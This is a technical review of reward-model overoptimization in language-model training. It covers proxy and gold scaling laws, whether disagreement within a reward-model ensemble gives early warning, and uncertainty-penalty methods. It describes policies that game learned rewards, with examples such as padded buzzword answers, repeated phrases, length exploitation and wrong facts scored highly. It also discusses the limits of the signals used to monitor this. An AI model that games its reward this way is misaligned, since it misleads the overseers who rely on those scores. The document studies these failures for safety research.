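# Reward-model ensemble disagreement as an early warning of overoptimization

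## Background: proxy rewards, gold rewards and the point where they part

Overoptimization is the loss of quality that occurs when developers train a language model too hard against a learned measure of quality. At first the measure and the quality rise together, but later the measure keeps rising while the quality falls. This problem comes with the usual way of training chat assistants from human preferences. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate it, and then adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores. One proposed safeguard is to train several reward models and watch for their scores to diverge, though researchers disagree about how much warning that gives.

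### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. Developers take off the layer that predicts the next word and put on a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Their training data contain no such numbers. They contain comparisons: a rater saw two responses to one prompt and picked one. So the training needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise contests from 1952. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write it as

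P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and about 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

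### Optimizing a policy, and measuring how far it has moved

The policy is the language model that developers optimize against the reward model. In best-of-n, the simplest method, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger n means more optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the weights over thousands of steps. At each step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes a small update that raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Developers usually penalize drift from the initial policy, so PPO maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence between the current and initial policies.

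KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures that drift. Write π₀ for the initial policy and π for the optimized one. Then

KL = the average, over responses y that π writes, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A KL of 0 means the policy hasn't changed. If every response π writes were e (about 2.7) times as probable under π as under π₀, the KL would be 1 nat.

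For best-of-n there is a formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the initial policy's responses that score below it. For a single random response u is uniform. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), because all the other draws have to fall below it. The KL is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u under this density is −1/n. So

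KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 nats, which is why best-of-n quickly becomes compute-intensive.

The derivation assumes that the same response almost never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound, not an equality. In their example, a policy has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close for long free-form answers, where any exact wording is very improbable, but it can be far off for yes-or-no questions. The horizontal axis of the curves below can therefore overstate the true KL for such questions.

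### The synthetic gold experiment

Finding the point where score and quality diverge requires measuring quality at many different amounts of optimization. Human raters are poorly suited to this because the effects are small, so each estimate takes a large number of labels, and fitting a curve takes many estimates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a model to avoid collecting so many labels.

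"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold reward model and defines its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded both scores along the way. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

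The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. One of their sample prompts is the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (At n = 30,000 an answer about potholes brought the gold score back up to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, and the clean curve appears only in averages over many prompts.)

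With d = √KL as the measure of distance, two simple curves fitted the average gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it bends back down.

Setting the derivative to zero gives both peaks. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, and the gold score there is 1. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. Past that point, every extra sample lowers the average gold score. The score would return to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

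For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. Because of the exponential, the peak's location is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 403 nats when β is 0.25 and about 55 nats when β is one third. The same change in β moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 2.25. A small error in estimating β from the early part of a PPO run can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

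Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at the origin, and they concede that it probably fails there. Within each method, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and optimizing against larger proxies produced higher peak gold rewards. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL.

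*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a warning threshold in nats that works for one method doesn't carry over to the other. The proxy score gave no useful sign of when the gold score would start to fall. It grew roughly in line with √KL, but the researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for it. A KL penalty didn't help either, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this result might depend on the training settings.

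### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects and link each coefficient to one type of effect.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold score is then

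s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of every apparent gain is real. The real fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. This kind of noise slows the rise in gold score but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore use α to measure its effect, as the amount by which the gold score's initial slope falls short of the proxy's.

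The fall needs something else, and their candidate is extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the comparison data, and there the link between proxy and gold weakens. Their example is length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and it will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They hold this kind of error mostly responsible for β, an interpretation that fits the shape of the curves but that they didn't test separately. (It also fits their formula for repeated relabeling, in which fresh comparisons offset the β term and leave α alone.)

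If they are right, the errors that matter for the peak in gold reward are extrapolation errors. An ensemble can reveal such errors only if its reward models extrapolate differently.

The gold model is also a reward model, with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that results from this synthetic setting may not transfer to the real world because reward models correlate substantially with each other. When the gold and proxy models share a mistake, the experiment counts it as correct. A human judge might not, so the real curve could turn down earlier than the synthetic one. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what people want. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, which the policies of 2022 were not.

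### Where the scaling laws stand now

The rise and fall of the gold score has held up well outside the original setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement-learning curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

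Gao and colleagues did not settle the role of training data. More comparisons helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance, but the coefficients did not follow a simple law as the data grew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question with much larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192.

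Their theory treats alignment as picking a winner from a crowd of responses whose gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This σ is a spread, and has nothing to do with the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a gain much larger than the best of that many draws. Adding the limit that the KL budget K imposes, they prove that the gain in gold score is at most

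σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical upshot is that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

In the experiments, the height of the gold peak did grow like √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, that form explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. So the evidence for very slow, logarithmic growth is strong. The evidence for the square root is weaker, although it fits the larger proxies better when the labels are noiseless. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tried human preferences, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead of selection from a fixed pool of samples. Developers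 also can't use the law to predict where a particular run will peak, since σ and p are unknown when the judge is a human.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not show when further optimization will start to lower the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models that pick the better of two responses as judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before its verdict, agreed with the gold labels 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% after. The policy trained with the improved judge reached a gold Elo rating, computed from pairwise wins, of 803 and then fell to 501, a decline that the judge's high initial accuracy did not predict. The policy trained with the unimproved judge never got near 803, but its rating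 was 542 at the same late step. Raychev and colleagues note that the gold judge matched the preferences implied by reader votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, and that nobody has checked it against people on the stories the optimized policies wrote.

### Ensembles and their disagreement

That leaves signals that a developer can compute during the run. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the gold experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using an ensemble of five members. All five were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

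Such members share a backbone, the underlying pretrained language model, and together form a fine-tune ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, the backbones also come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds, which takes far more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues built both kinds.

Disagreement is the spread of the members' scores for one response. With k members and an average score r̄(x, y), the usual measure is the variance:

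disagreement(x, y) = (1/k) · Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))².

Averaging the ensemble's disagreement over the policy's current responses gives one number for each point in a training run. Computing it requires k scores per response instead of one, but no human labels or gold model.

Reward models in an ensemble can predict the same preferences and still give different scores, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to all of a model's scores for prompt x changes none of its predicted preferences, so two members can learn different constants. Suppose member A scores two responses 1.0 and 0.2, and member B scores them 5.0 and 4.2. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, so both members predict that the first response will win 69% of the time. Yet the variance of their scores is 4 for each response, entirely because of the different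 constants.

This doesn't affect a single reward model, because a constant can't change which of n responses scores highest. The average of several members is safe for the same reason. But when the constants differ, the variance is unreliable, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that order statistics such as the median and minimum become meaningless. They add a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss, where y⁺ is the preferred and y⁻ the rejected response. This pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. In the example, both members would move towards 0.4 and −0.4, and the false disagreement would vanish.

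Ensemble members' scores can differ by constants that vary from prompt to prompt, so the shift Gao and colleagues applied, one constant per model to bring the initial policy's average to zero, does not make the scores comparable. Subtracting each member's average score over a batch of initial-policy responses to the same prompt would remove these differences. The members' scales can also differ. When labels never contradict the gold score, as in the original experiment, training can keep increasing a model's confidence by widening the gaps between its scores, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies afterwards against softer labels. Without a common zero and scale, measured disagreement may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

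Even a developer who has taken care of all this can't see the gold curve in deployment. The developer must use the proxy score and the KL, which both keep rising, and the disagreement among the ensemble members to decide when to stop. An alarm based on disagreement would be useful if it went off before the gold peak, with a lead (the amount of optimization between the alarm and the peak) long enough to act on.

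## The case that disagreement gives warning

Researchers who expect disagreement to give warning reason that neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds should agree where the data constrain them and diverge elsewhere. Training constrains a network's outputs on the training data and, more loosely, on nearby inputs. Many functions that fit the training data equally well differ on other inputs, and the random seed determines which one a training run produces.

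Comparison data constrains a reward model only on responses like those it contains, and optimization moves the policy away from such responses. If the ensemble members extrapolate differently, a response that one member badly overrates will get ordinary scores from the others, and the variance will be large. Average disagreement would then rise as the policy moves away from the comparison data, and a developer could stop the run before the gold score falls.

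### From deep ensembles to reward models

The argument goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), who wanted to detect unreliable network predictions without much computation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they trained about five networks on the full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order, and averaged the predictions. They also tried training each network on a bootstrap resample, which is N items drawn with replacement from a dataset of N. That made the results worse, probably because each network sees only about 63% of the distinct items.

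In one test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. A digit classifier can't be right about a letter, so ideally it would spread its probability evenly over the ten digits. As the ensemble grew, its averaged predictions became much less confident for letters but stayed confident for digits. Ensembles also became less confident when networks trained on house numbers were shown photographs of objects, and when networks trained only on dogs were shown other things. But among the letters, the members agreed most about "I", and were wrong together, because it looks like the familiar digit 1.

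Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave every layer of every network fresh random weights, whereas the members of a fine-tuned reward-model ensemble start out identical except for the scoring layer. This difference may matter a great deal. Reward-model ensembles also use a cruder measure of uncertainty, the plain variance of the members' predictions. In a small regression test with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, the plain variance of five networks' predictions was a worse guide to uncertainty than a method in which each network also predicts its own variance.

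Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes down the assumption that the whole argument needs:

E[|proxy reward − true reward|] ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h),

where σ_m is the standard deviation across an ensemble, σ_h is the standard deviation across human annotators, and f increases in both. This is an upper bound on error, which is what an alarm requires. If disagreement is low, the error has to be small, or the alarm could stay silent while quality falls. The bound permits high disagreement with a small error, which would merely cause a false alarm. It has content only if f is small when both spreads are small, and a shared error is exactly the case where that fails.

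Singha assumes the bound holds and uses it to build a method that discounts rewards wherever either spread is large. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, the method cut incidents of reward hacking (raising a proxy reward without achieving what it stands for) by up to 93.6%. The ensembles were small networks that predict long-run reward, each with its own random starting weights, and the annotators were simulated. The result supports the idea in a setting close to the original deep ensembles, but it may not hold for language models fine-tuned from one backbone.

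### The experiment with language models

The main evidence on language models comes from Coste and colleagues. They took their 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on preference training. They built proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The gold model labelled one pair of responses to each of 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The resulting reward models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out comparisons correctly. In line with the earlier finding, the researchers trained every ensemble member on the same data. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps.

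They compared optimization against a single reward model with three ways of combining the members' scores:

- mean optimization: R(x, y) = r̄(x, y)
- worst-case optimization: R(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- uncertainty-weighted optimization: R(x, y) = r̄(x, y) − w · disagreement(x, y)

The weight w sets how heavily uncertainty weighting penalizes variance. Suppose four members give response A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give response B a score of 1.8. The mean for A is 2, so mean optimization picks A because of one member's high score. Worst-case optimization scores A at 1 and picks B. The variance for A is 4, so uncertainty weighting with w = 0.5 scores it at 2 − 0.5 · 4 = 0 and also picks B. If all five members had given A a 6, every rule would have picked A, even if it were a bad response.

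### How disagreement changed during training

Coste and colleagues plotted the variance among the ensemble's 44-million-parameter reward models during PPO. Without label noise, the variance started low and rose almost threefold under mean optimization. With 25% label noise, it started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. When they penalized variance with w = 0.1, it rose only about 20% in the noisy case and relatively little in the noiseless one. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

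As the argument predicts, PPO found responses that the members disagreed about when it maximized only their average score. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that it was exploiting whichever member overestimated. Their best-of-n results support that reading. When they ran best-of-n against each 44-million-parameter member separately, some members led to overoptimization and others did not, although they differed only in seed. The member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. So seeds alone produced reward models that extrapolate differently, and validation loss did not reveal the difference.

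The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because variance also grows when scores do. Suppose two members rank all responses identically, but their scales differ by 20%. When they score a response at 1 and 1.2, their variance is 0.01. When the policy later produces responses that they score at 3 and 3.6, the variance is 0.09, nine times as large, though their rankings still match. PPO is designed to raise scores, so some of the threefold rise could come from higher scores rather than from disagreement about which responses are better.

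Noisy labels raised disagreement before optimization began, so an alarm with a fixed threshold chosen on clean data might go off at step zero on noisy data. Setting the threshold as a multiple of the starting level would avoid that, but two runs that end at 3 and 2.5 times their starting levels aren't enough to choose the multiple.

### What penalizing disagreement achieved

Coste and colleagues mostly measured the gold score. In best-of-n with noisy labels, optimizing against a single reward model or the mean of five led to overoptimization, but worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization did not. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single model. Without label noise, the gain was up to about 30%, but this is a weak test of whether the methods prevent overoptimization, because the researchers found it hard to observe with clean labels and n no larger than 12,500.

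In PPO, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. When one noisy PPO experiment was extended to 10,000 steps, the ensemble runs stayed close to their best gold score. The results also held with 35% label noise. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

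These results show that ensembles help, but not that disagreement is what helps. Mean optimization ignores disagreement entirely, yet in best-of-n it achieved gains of the same order, up to about 30% and 75%. Averaging five scores cancels some of each member's individual noise, and that is useful whether or not anyone looks at the variance. The percentages are also hard to read, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Win rates are easier to interpret. Coste and colleagues counted how often the final answer beat one from a policy optimized against a single reward model, as judged by gold score. With 25% label noise and w = 0.5 they found:

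| Optimization | Size of each member | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.9 |

The last column shows the part of the gain that comes from the variance penalty. In best-of-n this part is small, and it is close to zero with 44-million-parameter members, where the gold score rose by up to 75%. In PPO the penalty accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage over a single reward model when the members are smallest, and about half when they are largest. These differences are rough, because the PPO win rates varied by three or four points depending on which single model served as the comparison. PPO can shift the policy towards responses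 that a faulty member scores highly, whereas best-of-n can only choose among responses the initial policy writes, so it makes sense that watching for disagreement matters more with PPO, the stronger optimizer.

The sample answers show the kind of failure the variance penalty removes. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO against a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the penalty avoided this repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Presumably none of the five small reward models could detect the error, so they disagreed little about it.

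### From mitigation to warning

None of these results test whether disagreement works as an alarm. A variance penalty compares responses at the same point in training, and it can help as long as worse responses tend to have higher variance. It needs no threshold or stopping decision. An alarm compares a run with its own past and has to go off at the right time. Disagreement could therefore work as a penalty but be useless as an alarm, for instance if it rose mainly after the gold peak. The reported rises compare only the start and end of training, so a threefold rise over 3,000 steps could have happened early or late.

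An alarm based on disagreement could also work well even if a penalty achieved little. This would happen if average disagreement rose reliably before the gold peak but did little to identify which individual responses were bad. A penalty's success at reducing overoptimization is therefore only indirect evidence that disagreement gives warning. It makes it more plausible that disagreement carries information about error, but it doesn't show whether disagreement rises before the gold peak.

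Coste and colleagues instead concluded from the 10,000-step runs that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which would make a warning unnecessary. One set of runs, with 44-million-parameter reward models and another reward model as the judge, is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Coste and colleagues call for replication with larger models and other datasets, and for tests in which developers retrain the reward models on new comparisons as the policy changes.

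### Uncertainty penalties in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly done the same, putting uncertainty into the training objective instead of just monitoring it. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes uncertainty in reward modelling as having gone from a quantity that developers ignored to a core part of training. The methods use different uncertainty signals.

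*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty to limit how far the policy may move, without changing the reward score. A change in a response's probability counts more toward a fixed limit when the reward for that response is more uncertain. Under an assumed model of noisy rewards, this weighting makes the trained policy less likely to end up worse than the initial one.

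*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes unusual responses without using an ensemble. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model.) The penalty is based on the internal features h that one reward model computes for a response, and on the covariance Σ of those features over responses from the initial policy. It grows with √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), which is large when a response differs from the initial policy's responses in directions where those responses vary little. This measures directly how unusual a response is, instead of inferring it from disagreement between reward models. The penalty can therefore react to an unusual response that five reward models would all overrate, but it can also react to an unusual response that is good.

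#### Rewards as distributions

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, asked which penalty a developer ought to use. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution p over possible rewards, which an ensemble can approximate. Then they imagine an adversary who may swap p for a more pessimistic distribution Q but has to pay λ · KL(Q, p) for the change, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty in PPO. The adversary's best choice makes low rewards more probable, in proportion to e^(−r/λ), and the effective reward works out as

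R = −λ · log E_p[e^(−r/λ)].

When λ is very large, the adversary can't change anything, so R is the mean. As λ approaches zero, R approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², R is exactly μ − σ²/(2λ), which is uncertainty weighting with w = 1/(2λ). The three rules that Coste and colleagues compared as separate heuristics are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula.

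The formula also shows where the variance penalty goes wrong. Response A from the earlier example had scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. With w = 0.5, and therefore λ = 1, uncertainty weighting gave it a score of 0, lower than any member's, while the exact formula gives 1.22. The variance penalty is the same whether one member scores a response far above the others or equally far below them. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' actual scores could justify a value below the lowest of them.

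Their recommended weight is also far from what worked in practice. At the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, w = 1/(2λ) is 50, which is 100 times the weight of 0.5 that produced the win rates above. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's λ to differ from the policy's, and they suggest that a hand-tuned weight may be compensating for poorly calibrated variances. If so, a developer can't yet read the amount of uncertainty directly from a chart of the raw variance.

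Small ensembles make this worse. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71% with five members and 20% with 51. Averaging over many responses would make an alarm's readings less noisy, but the same five members score every response, so their individual biases don't average out completely.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its result depends on the variance tracking real uncertainty about the reward. The minus sign on the variance term also depends on the choice to assume an adversary. If a standard Bayesian calculation replaces the adversary, with e^(r/λ) playing the role of the probability of success, the same steps give μ + σ²/(2λ), and uncertainty makes a response more attractive. Penalizing disagreement is therefore a decision to be cautious about reward hacking, and the mathematics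 gives a consistent way to apply that caution.

#### Intervals from a single model

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, regard ensembles as too computationally demanding for large models, so they train one reward model to predict a range of scores. The model outputs several quantiles and uses the median as the score. The researchers then use held-out data to decide how wide an interval around the median must be to contain the true score 90% of the time, a procedure called conformal prediction. The interval's width is the uncertainty signal.

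They use it to correct a weakness of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to a prompt and judges each against the group's average. In their illustration a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8 and a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, which lifts the group average to 9. GRPO then discourages the concise answer and strongly encourages the padded one. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's influence by

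signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response),

where the noise variance comes from the width of its interval. A wide interval brings the factor close to zero.

Their experiments test whether the uncertainty signal identifies reliable predictions. On three preference datasets, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the error was 1.48 for a randomly chosen half, 0.47 for the half with the lowest deep-ensemble uncertainty, and 0.38 for the half chosen by their own method, which also had the lowest error on the other two datasets. This appears to be strong support for ensembles as well.

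But the paper's R², the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.56 for the random half to 0.63 for the ensemble's. Together, the error and R² figures imply that the true scores varied about 60% less in the ensemble's half than in the random half. Much of the drop in error therefore came from selecting responses whose scores lie close together and are easy to predict. Averaging the members' predictions may account for some of the rest.

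*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* claims in its abstract to reduce reward hacking, but it reports results only for prediction on fixed test sets. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests with an actively optimized policy to future work. They also warn that severe distribution shift during optimization may undermine the intervals, since the guarantee behind them assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones. Responses from a policy near its gold peak are likely to violate that assumption.

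#### Disagreement alongside true performance

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, come closer to testing whether disagreement gives warning, because they recorded disagreement and true performance during the same runs. They prepared three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, varying how strongly the first stage of training held each one to its starting point. They optimized each version against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, trained on different bootstrap resamples, and measured true performance as accuracy on grade-school math problems.

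Average disagreement rose from 1.80 in the least tightly constrained version to 2.03 in the next and 2.09 in the most tightly constrained. The researchers' measure of accumulated hacking damage rose in the same order, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The researchers also report that disagreement correlated with the gap between proxy and true reward within each run, though they describe the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

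This is thin evidence. With only three conditions, two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order by chance one time in six. The gap is also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues define it as proxy reward minus true reward, each relative to its starting value, and report that it was mostly negative. A negative gap means the true reward was outpacing the proxy, but they interpret it as the proxy overestimating performance. A correlation over a whole run also would not show whether disagreement or the gap moved first.

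One of their observations weakens their initial argument. The policy with the highest disagreement wrote the responses closest to the reward models' training data, as measured by one member's internal features. If this holds with more than three conditions, disagreement doesn't simply measure distance from the data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds a negative result for selection by disagreement.

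## The case that members with one backbone fail together

Disagreement can warn of overoptimization only if the ensemble members make different mistakes, and members fine-tuned from the same backbone have little room to differ. Before fine-tuning, the backbone already converts each response into internal features that track properties such as length, layout and tone. Fine-tuning can fit most of the preference data just by adjusting how much each feature counts toward the reward.

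The earlier example of a bad extrapolation was length. Every member can inherit the same length feature from the backbone and give it a positive weight. If the policy then writes longer and longer answers, its scores from all the members rise together, and a developer who is waiting for the scores to diverge sees no reason to stop training.

### What members inherit from a backbone

The mechanism is easiest to see in image recognition. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang's *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compares networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on new tasks, such as reading chest X-rays, with networks trained on the same tasks from random weights. Two fine-tuned networks tended to get the same images wrong and had similar features. Their centered kernel alignment, which runs from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for essentially identical ones, was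 0.82 in an early group of layers, against less than 0.01 for a pair trained from scratch. It fell to 0.16 in the last group, so fine-tuning changed the layers nearest the output most.

Neyshabur and colleagues could also blend the weights of two fine-tuned networks in any proportion without a drop in performance, which means that both were in the same basin, a region of weights where the error is low throughout. Blending two networks trained from scratch hurt performance, even when both had started from the same random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough to make networks alike, and the similarity seems to come from pretraining.

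Language models are less uniform. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from one pretrained language model can settle in a few different basins, and that models in different basins can generalize differently to unfamiliar data. That fits Coste and colleagues' finding that some members of an ensemble led to overoptimization and others didn't, even though they differed only in their seed. Sharing a backbone apparently limits how differently members extrapolate, but doesn't make them all extrapolate the same way.

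*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that reward models keep some of what their backbones learned. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two open families of language models, with identical comparisons and settings. They then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love". With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

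Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to close the gap between these two families, and even that many didn't close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen. Coste and colleagues trained on 46,000 comparisons, so much of the backbone's influence probably remained in their reward models. Christian and colleagues' experiment shows that a backbone's influence persists through reward-model training, but it compared different model families on one-word answers. It didn't measure how closely two members with the same backbone agree on a long, strange response.

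### Five backbones that differ only by chance

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving suggested in 2022 that reward-model ensembles did poorly in their experiments because the members shared a pretrained model. Testing this requires several backbones that differ only in their seeds, but developers rarely pretrain the same language model twice. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an open Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each run's seed determined its initial weights and which part of the pretraining corpus it saw. They then fine-tuned every backbone five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

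There were three tasks:

- TL;DR: summarizing Reddit posts.
- Helpfulness: writing an assistant's next turn in a conversation.
- XSum/NLI: summarizing news articles without adding anything that the article doesn't support.

For the first two, the reward models learned from human raters' choices rather than a synthetic gold model's labels. For the third, they learned to predict whether one text supports another, and they scored each summary on its own.

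The 25 models for a given task and size were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models predicted 71.4% of human choices on TL;DR and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. A developer relying on ordinary validation would have had no reason to prefer one backbone over another.

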